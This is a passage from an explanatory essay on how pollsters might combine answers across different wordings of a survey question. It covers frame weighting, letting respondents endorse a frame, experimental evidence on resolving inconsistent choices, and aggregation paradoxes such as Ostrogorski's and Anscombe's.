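Berriaud and Wattenhofer object that these weights can change abruptly. Suppose three frames lie close together in a row. Almost every possible wording is nearest to one of the outer two, so the middle frame gets almost no weight. But if the three coincide exactly, they tie for every wording and split the weight equally, so the middle frame's weight jumps to a third of the total. If similar wordings give different results, someone could manipulate the average by placing two wordings with 45 percent support on either side of one with 65 percent. The average would fall to about 45 percent. With Berriaud and Wattenhofer's method, the three would have nearly equal weights and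 the average would be about 52 percent.

Neither paper is about survey frames, so applying either method to them is an inference. The proof by Procaccia and colleagues also assumes that people value similar things similarly. That may be reasonable for two similar descriptions of Paris, but frames often violate it. A small change of wording, such as from "forbid" to "not allow", can change the result substantially.

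### Close in words, far apart in effect

Both methods require someone to decide what counts as similar. Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave the distance measure to the user, so the pollster's discretion moves from the weights to the measure. An invented example shows how much this can matter. A city asks whether to permit a rally, using three frames:

- **Allow:** "Should the city allow the rally?"
- **Forbid:** "Should the city forbid the rally?"
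- **Violence:** "Given the risk of violence in the streets, should the marchers get a permit?"

One measure of distance is roughly how many words differ, and another is the difference in support for a permit. This table uses the ball method on a line, with a radius of 4 on both scales:

| Frame | Would permit | Position by wording | Position by result | Weight by wording | Weight by result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
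| Allow | 45% | 0 | 45 | 26% | 28% |
| Forbid | 65% | 1 | 65 | 26% | 44% |
| Violence | 43% | 10 | 43 | 47% | 28% |
| **Average support** | | | | **49%** | **53%** |

The rally loses if framings are compared by wording, because "allow" and "forbid" are then near-copies and share their weight. It wins if they are compared by result, which makes "allow" and "violence" the near-copies instead. It also wins, with 51 percent, if all the framings are weighted equally.

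The result also depends on the radius. If the pollster measures distance by wording but uses a radius of 1 instead of 4, support rises to just over 50 percent. A very small or very large radius gives nearly equal weights, because the balls then either don't overlap or overlap almost completely. Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that a pollster can make the result less sensitive to any one radius by averaging over a range of them, though the pollster still has to choose the range.

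Counting words is crude, and the pollster could instead use embeddings, as Procaccia and colleagues did. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Embeddings also suit Berriaud and Wattenhofer's method, which guarantees symmetry for ordinary straight-line distance but not for every other measure. However, "allow" and "forbid" appear in much the same contexts, so embeddings may well place them close together despite their different effects.

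*Hidden Distances* (Knudsen, Høst-Madsen and colleagues, 2026), a study of voting advice, suggests that such technical choices can have large consequences. It examines a Danish application that compares voters' and candidates' answers to 29 questions. The application treats the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" as equal to the step from neutral to "agree". When the researchers doubled the step from "agree" to "strongly agree", the best-matching candidate changed for up to 37.7 percent of simulated voters, although no answer had changed. They estimate that changing this distance could shift between 4 and 13 of the 175 seats elected in Denmark. These distances are between answers rather than questions, but they are just as hard to justify from evidence.

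*The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) distinguishes the people who write an application's questions from those who choose its distance measure and weights, because each group can manipulate the recommendations in a different way. A pollster who writes the framings and also decides which ones are similar can manipulate the results in both ways.

### Can the answers show which frames are copies?

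Tideman's definition of clones depends only on how voters rank the candidates, so nobody has to judge whether two candidates are alike. A pollster could similarly treat two framings as copies if the same people give the same answers under both. This would avoid arguments about whether the framings' wording or embeddings are similar, but each person would have to answer under both framings, and random variation in people's answers would make even identical framings look somewhat different.

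A split-ballot survey can't show whether the same people would answer the same way under different frames, but comparing subgroups helps. If 80 percent of Republicans and 30 percent of Democrats choose X under one frame, and the figures are reversed under another, the frames aren't copies, even if the totals match.

The deeper problem is that weighting frames by their results is circular, because those same results are then averaged using the weights. Suppose five people independently write frames, and support for X is 55 percent under four of them and 35 percent under the fifth. With equal weights, the average is 51 percent. If the pollster measures distance by results, the four that agree count as copies and share half the weight, the fifth gets the other half, and the average falls to 45 percent. Agreement between independent frames is normally evidence that a majority is real, but this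 method treats it as repetition. It also gives a single extreme frame far more influence than equal weighting would.

Sampling error can also make identical frames look different, especially when samples are small. If 250 people answer under each of two identical frames, the difference between the results has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points.

A pollster could reduce the circularity by using other questions to measure how much the framings differ. If "forbid" and "not allow" have produced different results on a dozen earlier topics, the pollster can treat them as distinct before seeing any answers about the rally. Deciding this in advance also prevents anyone from choosing the measure that gives the result they want. But the pollster still cannot tell whether framings agree because they are nearly copies or because opinion is settled.

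Distinguishing near-copies from framings that only produce similar results requires information about the framings themselves. The pollster could record who wrote each one and from what material, or ask a separate sample what came to mind on reading it, as Zaller and Feldman did with survey questions. Framings that bring the same considerations to mind could then share weight, whether or not they produce the same result. Coders would still have to judge which remarks express the same consideration, but other people could check their work.

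With only a handful of frames, it may be simplest to sort them into groups in advance, give each group the same weight and split that weight equally among its frames. Berriaud and Wattenhofer want weights that change smoothly, and they note that moving one frame to a different group can change them abruptly. But readers can see every judgment and recalculate the result. If reasonable people would group the frames differently, the pollster can publish the average for each grouping. In the rally example, putting "allow" with "forbid" gives 49 percent, while putting "allow" with "violence" gives 54.5, so the poll would not establish whether a majority wants to permit the rally.

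## Should respondents choose the framing themselves?

Whatever weights a pollster uses, someone other than the respondents decides how much each frame counts. Under frame endorsement, the respondents decide this themselves by each choosing a frame after seeing them all.

### Preferences about preferences

The idea behind this comes from philosophy and economics in the 1970s. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished between wanting something and wanting to want it. An addict may crave a drug and also wish the craving had no power over them. Richard Jeffrey's *Preference among Preferences* (1974) applied this to decision theory, with the example of a smoker who prefers smoking but would prefer to prefer not smoking. The economist Amartya Sen generalised it in *Rational Fools* (1977). Someone may rank the same outcomes one way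 by self-interest and another way by moral principle, and Sen called a ranking of these rankings a meta-ranking.

Switchers in the hundred-person example also have two rankings, one under each frame. A switcher who endorses frame 1 ranks the first ranking above the second, which is about the smallest meta-ranking possible. In the rally example, a switcher has to decide whether the city should act on their concern for free speech or their concern for public safety.

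The match with Frankfurt and Sen is inexact, because a respondent might choose a frame for its clearer wording, or because seeing the other frame changed their mind. Neither reason is a wish about which preferences to have. A pollster would have to ask respondents for their reasons to tell these cases apart.

The main argument for endorsement is that it takes power away from the designer of the poll. Averaging splits the switchers evenly and a count of consistent respondents drops them, but endorsement gives each switcher a full vote to use as they choose. If each person's answer counts under the frame they endorse, the designer also can't change the result by adding copies of a frame, because someone who settles on X can pick any frame that leads them to X. One hostile frame can't block a majority either. The designer still has some influence through the choice of frames, since nobody can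 endorse a frame they never see. The proposal also assumes that people can judge frames sensibly, which fits Druckman's view that citizens mostly use frames competently.

### One frame each, or one frame for everyone?

The pollster can use the endorsements either to count each person's answer under the frame that person endorses, or to choose one frame by vote and count everyone's answers under it.

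In the individual version, X gets its 45 consistent supporters plus every switcher who endorses frame 1. X needs only six of the 20 switchers for a 51 to 49 majority, while Y, with 35 consistent supporters, needs 16. If the switchers divide equally, X gets 55, which is also the cross-frame average.

Under the collective version, everyone has a reason to vote on the frame, including people whose own answers never change. Frame 1 makes X win by 65 to 35 and frame 2 makes Y win by 55 to 45. A consistent supporter of X therefore does best to vote for frame 1, even if they think frame 2 is the fairer question. If all the consistent respondents vote this way, the results are:

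| Switchers who endorse frame 1 | Individual version | Vote on the frames | Result under the winning frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Y wins 51–49 | Frame 2 wins 51–49 | Y wins 55–45 |
| 6 | X wins 51–49 | Frame 1 wins 51–49 | X wins 65–35 |
| 10 | X wins 55–45 | Frame 1 wins 55–45 | X wins 65–35 |
| 16 | X wins 61–39 | Frame 1 wins 61–39 | X wins 65–35 |

The vote on the frames has become a vote on X and Y. It picks the same winner as the individual version, but the second count exaggerates the margin. With six switchers for frame 1, a two-point lead becomes a 30-point lead.

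Honest voting could produce a different winner. Suppose 6 switchers endorse frame 1 and 14 endorse frame 2, while the 80 consistent respondents ignore their own interests and divide equally over which question is fairer. Frame 2 wins by 54 to 46, and Y then wins by 55 to 45. Some supporters of X would have helped to defeat X by voting for the frame they thought fairer, and they would be unlikely to vote that way again.

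If a pollster let only the switchers vote on the frame, since only their answers depend on it, consistent respondents could gain by posing as switchers. In the same example, frame 2 would win by 14 votes to 6 if everyone answered honestly. But if nine consistent supporters of X pretended to favour Y under frame 2, they could vote too, and frame 1 would win by 15 to 14. X would then win by 65 to 35.

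With more than two frames, the collective version is also vulnerable to vote-splitting. Suppose 51 people vote for frame 1 because they want X, and 49 vote for frame 2 because they want Y. If someone adds a near-copy of frame 1 and the 51 split 26 to 25 between the two similar frames, frame 2 wins with 49 votes and Y wins the poll. Tideman used the same tactic to become class treasurer.

The individual version avoids these problems, and it can be simpler still when the question has two answers. A switcher who endorses frame 1 has in effect chosen X, so the pollster might as well show everyone all the frames and ask, "Now that you have seen every version, what is your answer?" The only difference is that consistent respondents could then change their minds, which they cannot do by choosing between frames.

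### What do people do when they see their own inconsistency?

All this assumes that switchers can settle on one answer. The most thorough test is *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020), in which 596 Cornell University students made hypothetical investments for retirement. The students saw the same investments in seven formats. One, for example, showed two rounds of chance, and another combined them into a single set of probabilities. In one such pair, 25 percent chose a particular investment in the first format and 43 percent chose it in the second.

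The students first answered in each format separately. A computer then found pairs of conflicting answers and showed each pair on one screen. Students said whether it made sense to choose differently in the two situations. Those who thought the answers should match could pick either one, keep both after all, or reverse both. Where their choices ran in a circle, they could also rank the options. The computer then repeated the whole process.

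The researchers invited 275 of the students back two to four weeks later, and 237 came. Among the 237, the share of possible inconsistencies that occurred fell from 22.4 percent at the start of the first visit to 8.4 percent at the end of the second. When the computer showed them conflicting answers, they revised them to match 46.0 percent of the time. They changed only 1.9 percent of the pairs it showed them that already matched.

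The improvement was uneven. By the end, a third of the students had no inconsistencies left, but 15 percent still had more than five. Reconsidering also did not reduce violations of the principle that people should choose the same way between two later investments whether or not they have first turned down a safe one. Students broke this principle 13.9 percent of the time at the start and 14.2 percent at the end. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that some people may really care about what they gave up, though no simple version of that theory fitted the data.

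The researchers looked for a format whose first answers predicted people's final answers and found none. People did not even move towards the formats that looked simplest. An expert choosing the best frame for the students would therefore have had little evidence to guide the choice, which is a reason to ask the students which frame they endorse.

The other result is less encouraging. If reconsideration brings people closer to a stable preference, their final answers on the two visits should agree more often than their first answers. They did, but agreement rose only from 68.1 to 72.2 percent. Among students who faced the same sums of money both times, it rose from 72.5 to 77.7 percent, so more than a fifth of their considered choices still differed a few weeks later. A switcher who endorses one framing may well endorse the other when asked again.

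These students were choosing investments, where a mistake in arithmetic can explain conflicting answers. When someone changes their mind about a rally, there may be no such mistake to correct. The students also endorsed an answer rather than a frame, though with two options the difference is small.

### Why do some people keep both answers?

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, came closer to testing a preference about preferences. They offered 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, rules that would make choices for them. One rule was that if you choose A over B and B over C, you get A over C. People who rejected a rule made the choice themselves, and real money depended on the result. About 85 percent accepted each of six standard rules of rational choice. Only about 10 percent accepted a rule that did the opposite, so participants were not just agreeing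 to whatever the researchers offered.

People who had accepted a rule were no more likely to follow it. They broke it in 30 percent of their own choices between gambles, compared with 24 percent for those who had rejected it, a difference small enough to be chance. When the researchers pointed out the conflicts, people changed their choices 47 percent of the time and dropped the rule 13 percent of the time. In 37 percent of cases, they kept both the rule and the choice that broke it. These people resemble Frankfurt's addict, who believes he should act on one desire but acts on another.

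Earlier experiments found more resistance. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used a pair of problems devised by the economist Maurice Allais. A common version runs as follows:

- **Problem 1:** Take $1 million for certain, or a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing.
- **Problem 2:** Take an 11 percent chance of $1 million, or a 10 percent chance of $5 million.

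Many people take the certain $1 million in problem 1 and the chance of $5 million in problem 2. But problem 2 is problem 1 with an 89 percent chance of $1 million removed from both options. According to an axiom of the statistician Leonard Savage, something that both options share should not affect the choice between them, so people should take the safer option in both problems or the riskier option in both.

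Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people an argument against whatever they had chosen and let them choose again. The most common pattern was still to break the axiom. In a second experiment, people read arguments for both positions before choosing. Benjamin and colleagues report that these participants rated the argument against the axiom as more compelling, yet most of them obeyed the axiom in the Allais problem. So people can rate one argument as better and still give the answer that the other supports.

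Answering the two Allais problems differently is easier to defend than answering two versions of one question differently, because the two problems have different consequences. In *The Fourfold Pattern of Risk Attitudes in Choice and Pricing Tasks*, Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund (2010) studied a difference that is harder to defend. They had people price a gamble and also choose between the gamble and a sure amount. The two methods suggested different attitudes to risk, and the difference persisted even when participants could see both sets of answers and change them.

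The most relevant report for value questions is about the disease that threatens 600 people. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1984 that people who saw that their answers to the two versions conflicted were typically puzzled. They wanted to be consistent, but they still wanted to answer the two versions differently. Kahneman and Tversky compared this to a visual illusion that persists after the viewer has measured the lines. They described the reaction informally and gave no count of how many people had it, but it suggests that the students' success with investments may not carry over to moral questions.

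None of these experiments asked people to endorse a framing of a political question. Respondents to a poll on "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" might say that the two are separate questions and deserve separate answers. When Benjamin's students left a conflict unresolved, the reason they gave 57 percent of the time was that the two situations were different enough. If many respondents told a pollster this, it would be sensible to conclude that the two wordings don't belong in the same frame set.

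### What should happen to people who endorse both frames, or neither?

If switchers resolve their conflicts about as often as people did in the two larger experiments, about nine of the 20 in the table would settle on an answer. If three of the nine endorse frame 1 and six endorse frame 2, X leads by 48 to 41, with 11 undecided. X wins if the pollster leaves out the undecided or divides them equally, but loses if the pollster counts them for the status quo and the status quo is Y. So endorsement leaves fewer answers for the pollster to settle, but the pollster still needs one of the other methods for the rest.

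People are undecided for different reasons. Students who left a conflict alone said a quarter of the time that some of the options were equally good to them. It would be reasonable to count such people as half for each side or to let them abstain. Someone who thinks free speech and public safety both matter may instead reject each frame because it leaves something out, and want a question that mentions both.

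A question that combines the frames is easy to write. Benjamin and colleagues describe two earlier studies, one by McNeil, Pauker and Tversky (1988) and the other by Druckman, that presented a risky choice to some people in terms of lives saved, to others in terms of lives lost, and to others in both. The share taking the risk under the combined version fell between the other two. Druckman treated the combined result as a measure of preferences free of any one frame. McNeil and colleagues said only that the combined version draws attention to both sides of the outcome. Their caution seems right because each person saw only one version, so the middle figure could come from people weighing both descriptions or from some attending to the first and others to the second.

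Some emphasis frames may also be more persuasive than others. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman showed people arguments for and against a plan to limit urban growth, after asking other people how strong each argument was. Strong arguments on opposite sides tended to offset each other. When people saw a strong argument on one side and a weak one on the other, their opinions moved toward the strong one, and repeating the weak one did little to change that.

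This is partly reassuring, because a pollster can't sway answers just by repeating a frame. But a strong frame here means a persuasive one, and a vivid appeal to fear can persuade people without being a good reason. When respondents see all the frames at once, they may endorse the most vivid one, even if each gets the same space on the page.

Another option is to rely on the people who have thought hardest. Mongin (2019) proposes that experimenters collect subjects' reflective judgments as well as their choices, and use this evidence to identify a rational subgroup. If members of this subgroup endorse a decision rule, he argues, their endorsement justifies the rule in a way that ordinary choices do not. That may be a good way to evaluate a theory of rational choice, but in a public vote it would face the same objection as leaving out switchers, because somebody would have to decide whose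 reflective judgments count.

### Can a pollster tell whether the endorsed answer is better?

It would help to have some independent sign that people's second answers are better than their first. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, tested three methods for detecting choices that could be improved, in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. The methods were:

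- checking whether people misunderstood the facts of the problem;
- asking how confident they were in their choice;
- looking for the same pattern of behaviour in a similar task that has an objectively correct answer.

The three methods gave conflicting results. For example, the comparison with similar tasks treated people's reluctance to accept small gambles as a fault, the check for misunderstandings did not, and the confidence ratings implied that the people *without* this reluctance were the ones choosing badly. The check for misunderstandings was usually right when it flagged a choice, but it missed many choices that could objectively have been improved.

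These results don't count directly against endorsement, because none of the three methods showed people their conflicting answers. But they leave a pollster with no reliable standard for checking endorsement. They also suggest caution about asking respondents how sure they are and giving less weight to those who are unsure. Bernheim and colleagues found that people often report low confidence because the options seem nearly equal to them, or because they are unsure what they ought to value, not because they think they have chosen badly.

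Bernheim and colleagues distinguish several ways a decision can go wrong. People can misunderstand the options or their consequences, fail to find the option that best serves their aims, or have the wrong aims. The researchers argue that the last kind of failure may be impossible to prove. If someone understood the problem perfectly and chose the best way to achieve their aims, it is hard to say what evidence could show that they should have had different ones.

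With equivalency frames such as "forbid" and "not allow", the answer respondents endorse after seeing both wordings may be better informed than their first, because the comparison can reveal a slip. But someone who wavers between two emphasis frames may have understood both perfectly. Their endorsement is then a decision about what matters more, and it has authority because they made it, not because it corrects a mistake.

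### Do people just do what the pollster seems to want?

Showing people their own inconsistencies hints that they should remove them. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that the two main ways to test whether people regard such inconsistencies as mistakes both involve some "education" or "preaching". When participants respond by doing what they think the experimenter wants, researchers call it a demand effect.

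The pairs of matching answers in the Cornell experiment were partly a check on this. People left almost all of them alone, which shows that they do not change their answers merely because someone invites them to. But this is weak evidence about pressure to be consistent, because a student who believed that the researchers wanted matching answers would also have left the matching pairs alone and changed the others. The opposite rules that Nielsen and Rehbeck offered are a better check on blind agreement. Their participants could also restore consistency by dropping the rule, so the design did not favor one way of restoring it.

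This pressure is a smaller problem for a pollster than for the economists. The economists want to learn whether people accept a principle of consistency, which is what the pressure distorts. A pollster wants to learn which answer a switcher would settle on, and pressure to settle doesn't by itself favour X or Y. It could still make indifferent people look like supporters of one side. In the Cornell experiment, 9 percent of the explanations for a revision were that some of the options were equally good, and 38 percent were that answering all the questions had changed what the person wanted. The 38 percent is evidence that the procedure partly creates the preferences it measures.

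The order of the frames is a more direct threat, because it can favour one side. Suppose that eight of the 20 switchers stick with whichever frame they saw first. Of the other 12, two endorse frame 1 and ten endorse frame 2. If everyone sees frame 1 first, ten switchers choose X, which wins by 55 to 45. If everyone sees frame 2 first, only two do, and X loses by 47 to 53. Benjamin and colleagues randomised the order of their formats, and a pollster who did the same would get an average of 51 for X.

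Randomising the order in this way is fair to both frames, but it averages over the order effect without removing it. X's narrow majority would depend on splitting the eight sticky switchers evenly, just as an ordinary cross-frame average splits all 20. The pollster should also publish the result for each order. If X wins under one order and loses under the other, as here, the pollster should not report a majority for it.

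### Doesn't the endorsement question have a frame of its own?

Which framing respondents choose may depend on how the pollster asks them to choose. "Which version do you want us to go by?" may get a different answer from "Which version is fairest?" A respondent who wants the city to ban the rally could still think the question about free speech is fairer, and so might answer the two differently. If the wording does affect the result, the pollster seems to need a third question to decide between wordings of the second, and so on.

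Benjamin and colleagues' on-screen instructions told students that they had chosen one option in one question, "but" the other option in another question. The researchers now think that "but" hinted at an error, and recommend "and" instead. They also worry that giving an option the same label in two formats encouraged people to choose it both times.

Comparing experiments on Savage's axiom gives a larger example. Slovic and Tversky gave people arguments for and against it, and many rejected it. Nielsen and Rehbeck presented a closely related axiom as an abstract rule, illustrated with coloured circles, and 83 percent accepted it. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that the presentation explains much of the difference. A simple rule is attractive on its own, and nothing in Nielsen and Rehbeck's display reminded people why they might want to break it. When people later saw the rule beside a choice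 that broke it, they kept the rule and changed the choice only 34 percent of the time.

Even Savage's reconsideration depended on a new frame. In *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, Dietrich, Staras and Sugden examine how he broke his own axiom when he first met Allais's problems and then changed his mind. He redrew both problems as lotteries with 100 numbered tickets. In each problem, 89 of the tickets pay the same whichever option one takes, and the other 11 offer the same choice in both problems. He then changed one of his choices and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Somebody who finds Allais's reasoning convincing could reply that the tickets hide the important fact that one of the four options is a certainty.

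Frankfurt's theory faces a similar difficulty. Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a desire about one's desires is only another desire, so it is unclear why it should have special authority. One could ask whether the addict wants to want to be free of the craving, and repeat the question at each higher level. Frankfurt answered that people can end this regress by committing themselves decisively to one of their desires. That is easier to believe of someone who has struggled with an addiction for years than of someone who has spent 20 seconds on the last page of a survey.

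A more practical reply is that the regress is harmless if each step affects fewer people than the one before. A pollster can check this by giving two wordings of the endorsement question to random halves of the sample, or both wordings to the same people. Suppose six of the 20 switchers endorse frame 1 under both wordings, ten endorse frame 2 under both, and four depend on the wording. Support for X is then between 51 and 55, whereas before the endorsement question it was between 45 and 65. X has a majority under either wording, so the pollster doesn't need a third question.

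If only three switchers endorse frame 1 under both wordings and 13 endorse frame 2, the range is 48 to 52 and the result depends on the four remaining people. Another round of questions might settle their views. But the Cornell students' inconsistencies were still declining after eight rounds of reconsideration, which took about an hour at each visit, and few members of the public would sit through that for one question about a rally. More rounds would not help if a moral question works as Kahneman and Tversky described, with each version becoming appealing again whenever people reread it.

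## Does it matter whether people or framings are combined first?

When respondents endorse a frame, the pollster settles each person's answer and then counts people. A test for a frame-invariant majority works in the opposite order, because the pollster counts people under each frame and then compares the frames. The order can change the result, even if the pollster uses majority rule at both steps. Three people and three frames are enough to show this:

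| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Answer under most frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Yes | Yes | No | **Yes** |
| Person 2 | Yes | No | Yes | **Yes** |
| Person 3 | No | No | No | **No** |
| **Answer of most people** | **Yes** | **No** | **No** | |

Yes wins two to one in a people-first count, which uses the last column, but loses two to one in a frames-first count, which uses the bottom row. Yes also loses on the cross-frame average, because it accounts for four of the nine answers, or 44 percent.

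The average does not always match the frames-first result. If person 3 had said yes under frame 1, five of the nine answers would be yes, so the average would favor yes. The people-first result would still be yes, and the frames-first result would still be no.

There are 512 ways to fill in a table of this size, and the two orders disagree in 72 of them, or 14 percent. The average matches each order in half of those cases. These figures don't predict how often the orders would disagree in real polls, which have more people and in which each person's answers to different versions of a question tend to agree.

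### Where the difference comes from

Plain averaging gives the same result in either order. Let *Y*(*i*, *f*) be 1 if person *i* says yes under frame *f* and 0 otherwise. Give each person a weight *p*(*i*) and each frame a weight *w*(*f*), with each set of weights adding up to 1. Then

Σ_i *p*(*i*) [Σ_f *w*(*f*) *Y*(*i*, *f*)] = Σ_f *w*(*f*) [Σ_i *p*(*i*) *Y*(*i*, *f*)]

because both sides add up the same terms, *p*(*i*)*w*(*f*)*Y*(*i*, *f*), in a different order. The proof requires every person to have the same frame weights. Under frame endorsement, each person in effect puts all the weight on one frame, so the pollster can't recover the result from the ordinary total for each frame.

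The order matters when the pollster applies a threshold before the last step. In the three-person table, the people's average scores are 2/3, 2/3 and 0, and the framings' average scores are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3. Both sets add up to 4/3. Majority rule rounds each score to 0 or 1, after which the people's scores add up to 2 and the framings' to 1. If the pollster rounds only once, at the end, the order makes no difference.

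Nermuth (1992), in *Two-stage discrete aggregation*, gives an example with exam grades from 1 (best) to 5. One student's 20 grades average 1.45 and another's average 1.9. But if the university rounds each student's grade in every subject before averaging the subjects, the student with the 1.45 average finishes with a 2 and the other with a 1. The same could happen in a survey that uses a rating scale and rounds answers at an intermediate step.

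### Ostrogorski's and Anscombe's paradoxes

Political scientists and philosophers have studied a similar conflict in votes on several issues. This table, which has the same pattern as one in Kelly (1989), in *The Ostrogorski Paradox*, adds two people to the earlier example:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Yes | Yes | No | **Yes** |
| Person 2 | Yes | No | Yes | **Yes** |
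| Person 3 | No | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Person 4 | No | No | No | **No** |
| Person 5 | No | No | No | **No** |
| **Answer of most people** | **No** | **No** | **No** | |

Suppose the columns are separate issues. One party favours yes on all three, its rival favours no, and people vote for the party they agree with on more issues. The yes party wins by three votes to two, although a majority favours no on each issue. Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt described this in 1976 and named it after Moisei Ostrogorski, who had argued that mixing issues in a single contest causes many problems.

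The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe published a related paradox in the same year. It affects referendums, whereas Ostrogorski's affects choices between parties. Suppose the five people vote on each issue separately. "No" wins all three votes, but persons 1, 2 and 3 are each on the losing side twice, so a majority of the voters lose on most of the issues.

A majority that holds under every framing can still conflict with what most people say under most framings. If the columns are frames, "no" has a frame-invariant majority of 60 percent, yet three of the five people say "yes" more often than "no". This could happen in the rally example if each supporter of a permit had a different worry, such as violence, cost or offence, and each frame mentioned one of those worries. Each frame would then lead a different supporter to say "no", while the opponents would say "no" every time.

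Unlike separate issues, all the frames lead to a single decision. If the columns in the original three-person table were issues, the public could adopt yes on the first and no on the other two. Each person would then get their way on two of the three issues, and nobody would have grounds for Anscombe's complaint. The conflict appears only when one answer has to cover all three columns. This conflict fits Bezembinder and van Acker's broader definition of Ostrogorski's paradox, which Grandi (2014), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, describes as any disagreement between the two ways of counting. Kelly shows that the version with a majority against the winner on every issue needs more than three voters.

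That strict version seems to be rare. According to *On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox* (2021), its probability never reaches 2 percent with three issues and a large electorate, and is nearly zero with four. These figures come from models of voters with views on separate issues, so they are weak evidence of how often it would occur with framings.

### When do the two orders agree?

The order doesn't matter if the overall majority is large enough. For no to win when each person's answers are combined first, more than half of the people must each say no under more than half of the framings, so more than a quarter of all answers must be no. The same minimum applies when each framing's answers are combined first, because more than half of the framings must each have a majority for no. Therefore, if at least 75 percent of all answers are yes, yes can't lose under either order. In large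 tables, the two orders can disagree when the share of yes answers is anywhere between about 25 and 75 percent.

This is a version of Carl Wagner's "rule of three-fourths" for Anscombe's paradox. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) proves that the rule still holds if voters give the issues different weights. Wagner's *Avoiding Anscombe's paradox* gives a more general bound. For example, if the majorities average at least 90 percent, no more than 20 percent of voters can disagree with more than half of the results.

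Replacing majority with another rule offers little help in closer contests. Nermuth considers rules that respect unanimity, treat all the answers in a group equally, and never turn a yes into a no because somebody has switched to yes. He proves that, for yes-or-no questions, the only such rules that always give the same result in either order give one answer a veto. If "no" has the veto, the result is yes only if every person says yes under every frame, which would almost never happen in a real poll.

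Relaxing the demand for equal treatment helps little. *Approximate Polymorphisms* (Chase, Filmus and colleagues, 2021) describes Dokow and Holzman's complete list of the cases where the order doesn't matter, provided that every person's answers are combined across frames by one rule and every frame's answers are combined across people by another. If the pollster combines people by majority, the rule for combining frames must use the answer from one frame, reverse the answer from one frame, or ignore the answers altogether. An ordinary poll avoids the problem in the first way, by using a single wording.

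A consistent majority can differ from a frame-invariant one because the two tests apply the same two rules in opposite orders, as the list shows. Courts face a similar conflict, called the discursive dilemma, when judges vote on several connected propositions.

Chase and colleagues also prove that, if the answers are random, rules that agree on nearly all tables must closely resemble rules that agree on every table, apart from a few known exceptions. Majority rule does not closely resemble any rule that agrees on every table, so interviewing more people would not eliminate the disagreement.

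These theorems cover every possible table, but real answers may follow a pattern that prevents conflict. Suppose an odd number of frames can be ranked from least to most favourable to yes, in the same order for everyone, and anyone who says yes under one frame also says yes under every more favourable one. This assumption extends Goldin and Reck's frame monotonicity to more than two frames. A person then says yes under most frames exactly when they say yes under the middle one. Most frames also have a majority for yes exactly when the middle one does. Combining people first or frames first therefore gives the same result as the middle frame, which a split-ballot survey can measure.

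People who move against the frames can break this agreement. Suppose 20 of 100 people always say yes, 10 never do, 35 say yes only under frame 1, and 35 say yes only under frame 3. Yes gets 55 percent under frames 1 and 3 and 20 percent under frame 2, so it wins the frames-first count. But 80 people say no under most frames. If the frames were separate issues, this pattern would meet the single-switch condition, which Baharav and colleagues show is enough to prevent Ostrogorski's paradox. It isn't enough for frames, because the combined answer can't be yes for frames 1 and 3 and no for frame 2.

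### What if people have several strengths of preference?

Yes-or-no answers leave out how strongly people feel. Economists represent strength of preference with a utility function, which gives each option a number. *Aggregating sets of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2013) lets each person have a set of these functions. The person may be undecided, or a planner may not know their exact preferences. A person prefers X to Y only if X scores at least as high on every function in the set, much as Salant and Rubinstein require someone to choose X in every frame.

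Danan and colleagues ask how society should combine these sets. They impose three main conditions:

- If X scores at least as high as Y on all of everyone's functions, it must do so on all of society's.
- Society's scores for X and Y must depend only on people's scores for those two options.
- If each person has only one function, society must have only one.

They prove that society must then take every possible combination of one function from each person and add the functions up, with a fixed weight for each person. Here is how that would work with two people, two frames and equal weights. The numbers are X's lead over Y in utility:

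| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | +3 | −1 |
| Person 2 | −2 | +2 |
| **Total** | **+1** | **+1** |

In a frames-first count, X is ahead by 1 under both frames. But Danan and colleagues' rule also combines person 1's −1 with person 2's −2, and person 1's +3 with person 2's +2. X's lead could be anything from −3 to +5, so the rule gives no verdict. They conclude that society cannot "resolve" the indeterminacy of its members. Society has more than one function if anyone whose preferences count does.

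This result is less of an obstacle for a pollster, who knows which frame produced each answer. In the model, each person's functions form a set without labels, so functions from the same frame can't be matched across people. A pollster can average each person's utilities with fixed frame weights before adding people together. In the example, person 1 averages +1 and person 2 averages 0, so X leads by 1. This method satisfies all three conditions if we restate them for labelled frames, and by the proof above, it gives the same result in either order.

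The later *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2014) also allows society to reach a verdict in more cases. Its theorem uses only the first condition and applies to one set of people at a time. Given a technical assumption, each of society's functions must still be a weighted sum of one function from each person, but society need not include every combination. Society can have a complete ranking even if none of its members does. It can also be undecided when every member has a complete ranking, because the weights given to different people may not be settled.

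Neither theorem determines how much weight each person should have. To choose the weights, a pollster would have to compare how strong different people's preferences are. Most polls do not collect the information needed to do that, and people would probably disagree about how to measure strength of preference.

### What a split-ballot survey cannot show

The totals from a split-ballot survey are enough for a frames-first count or a cross-frame average, but not for a people-first count. In the original three-person table, yes gets two votes under frame 1 and one under each of the others. The totals would be the same if person 1 always said yes, person 2 said yes only under frame 1 and person 3 always said no. But yes would then lose the people-first count two to one.

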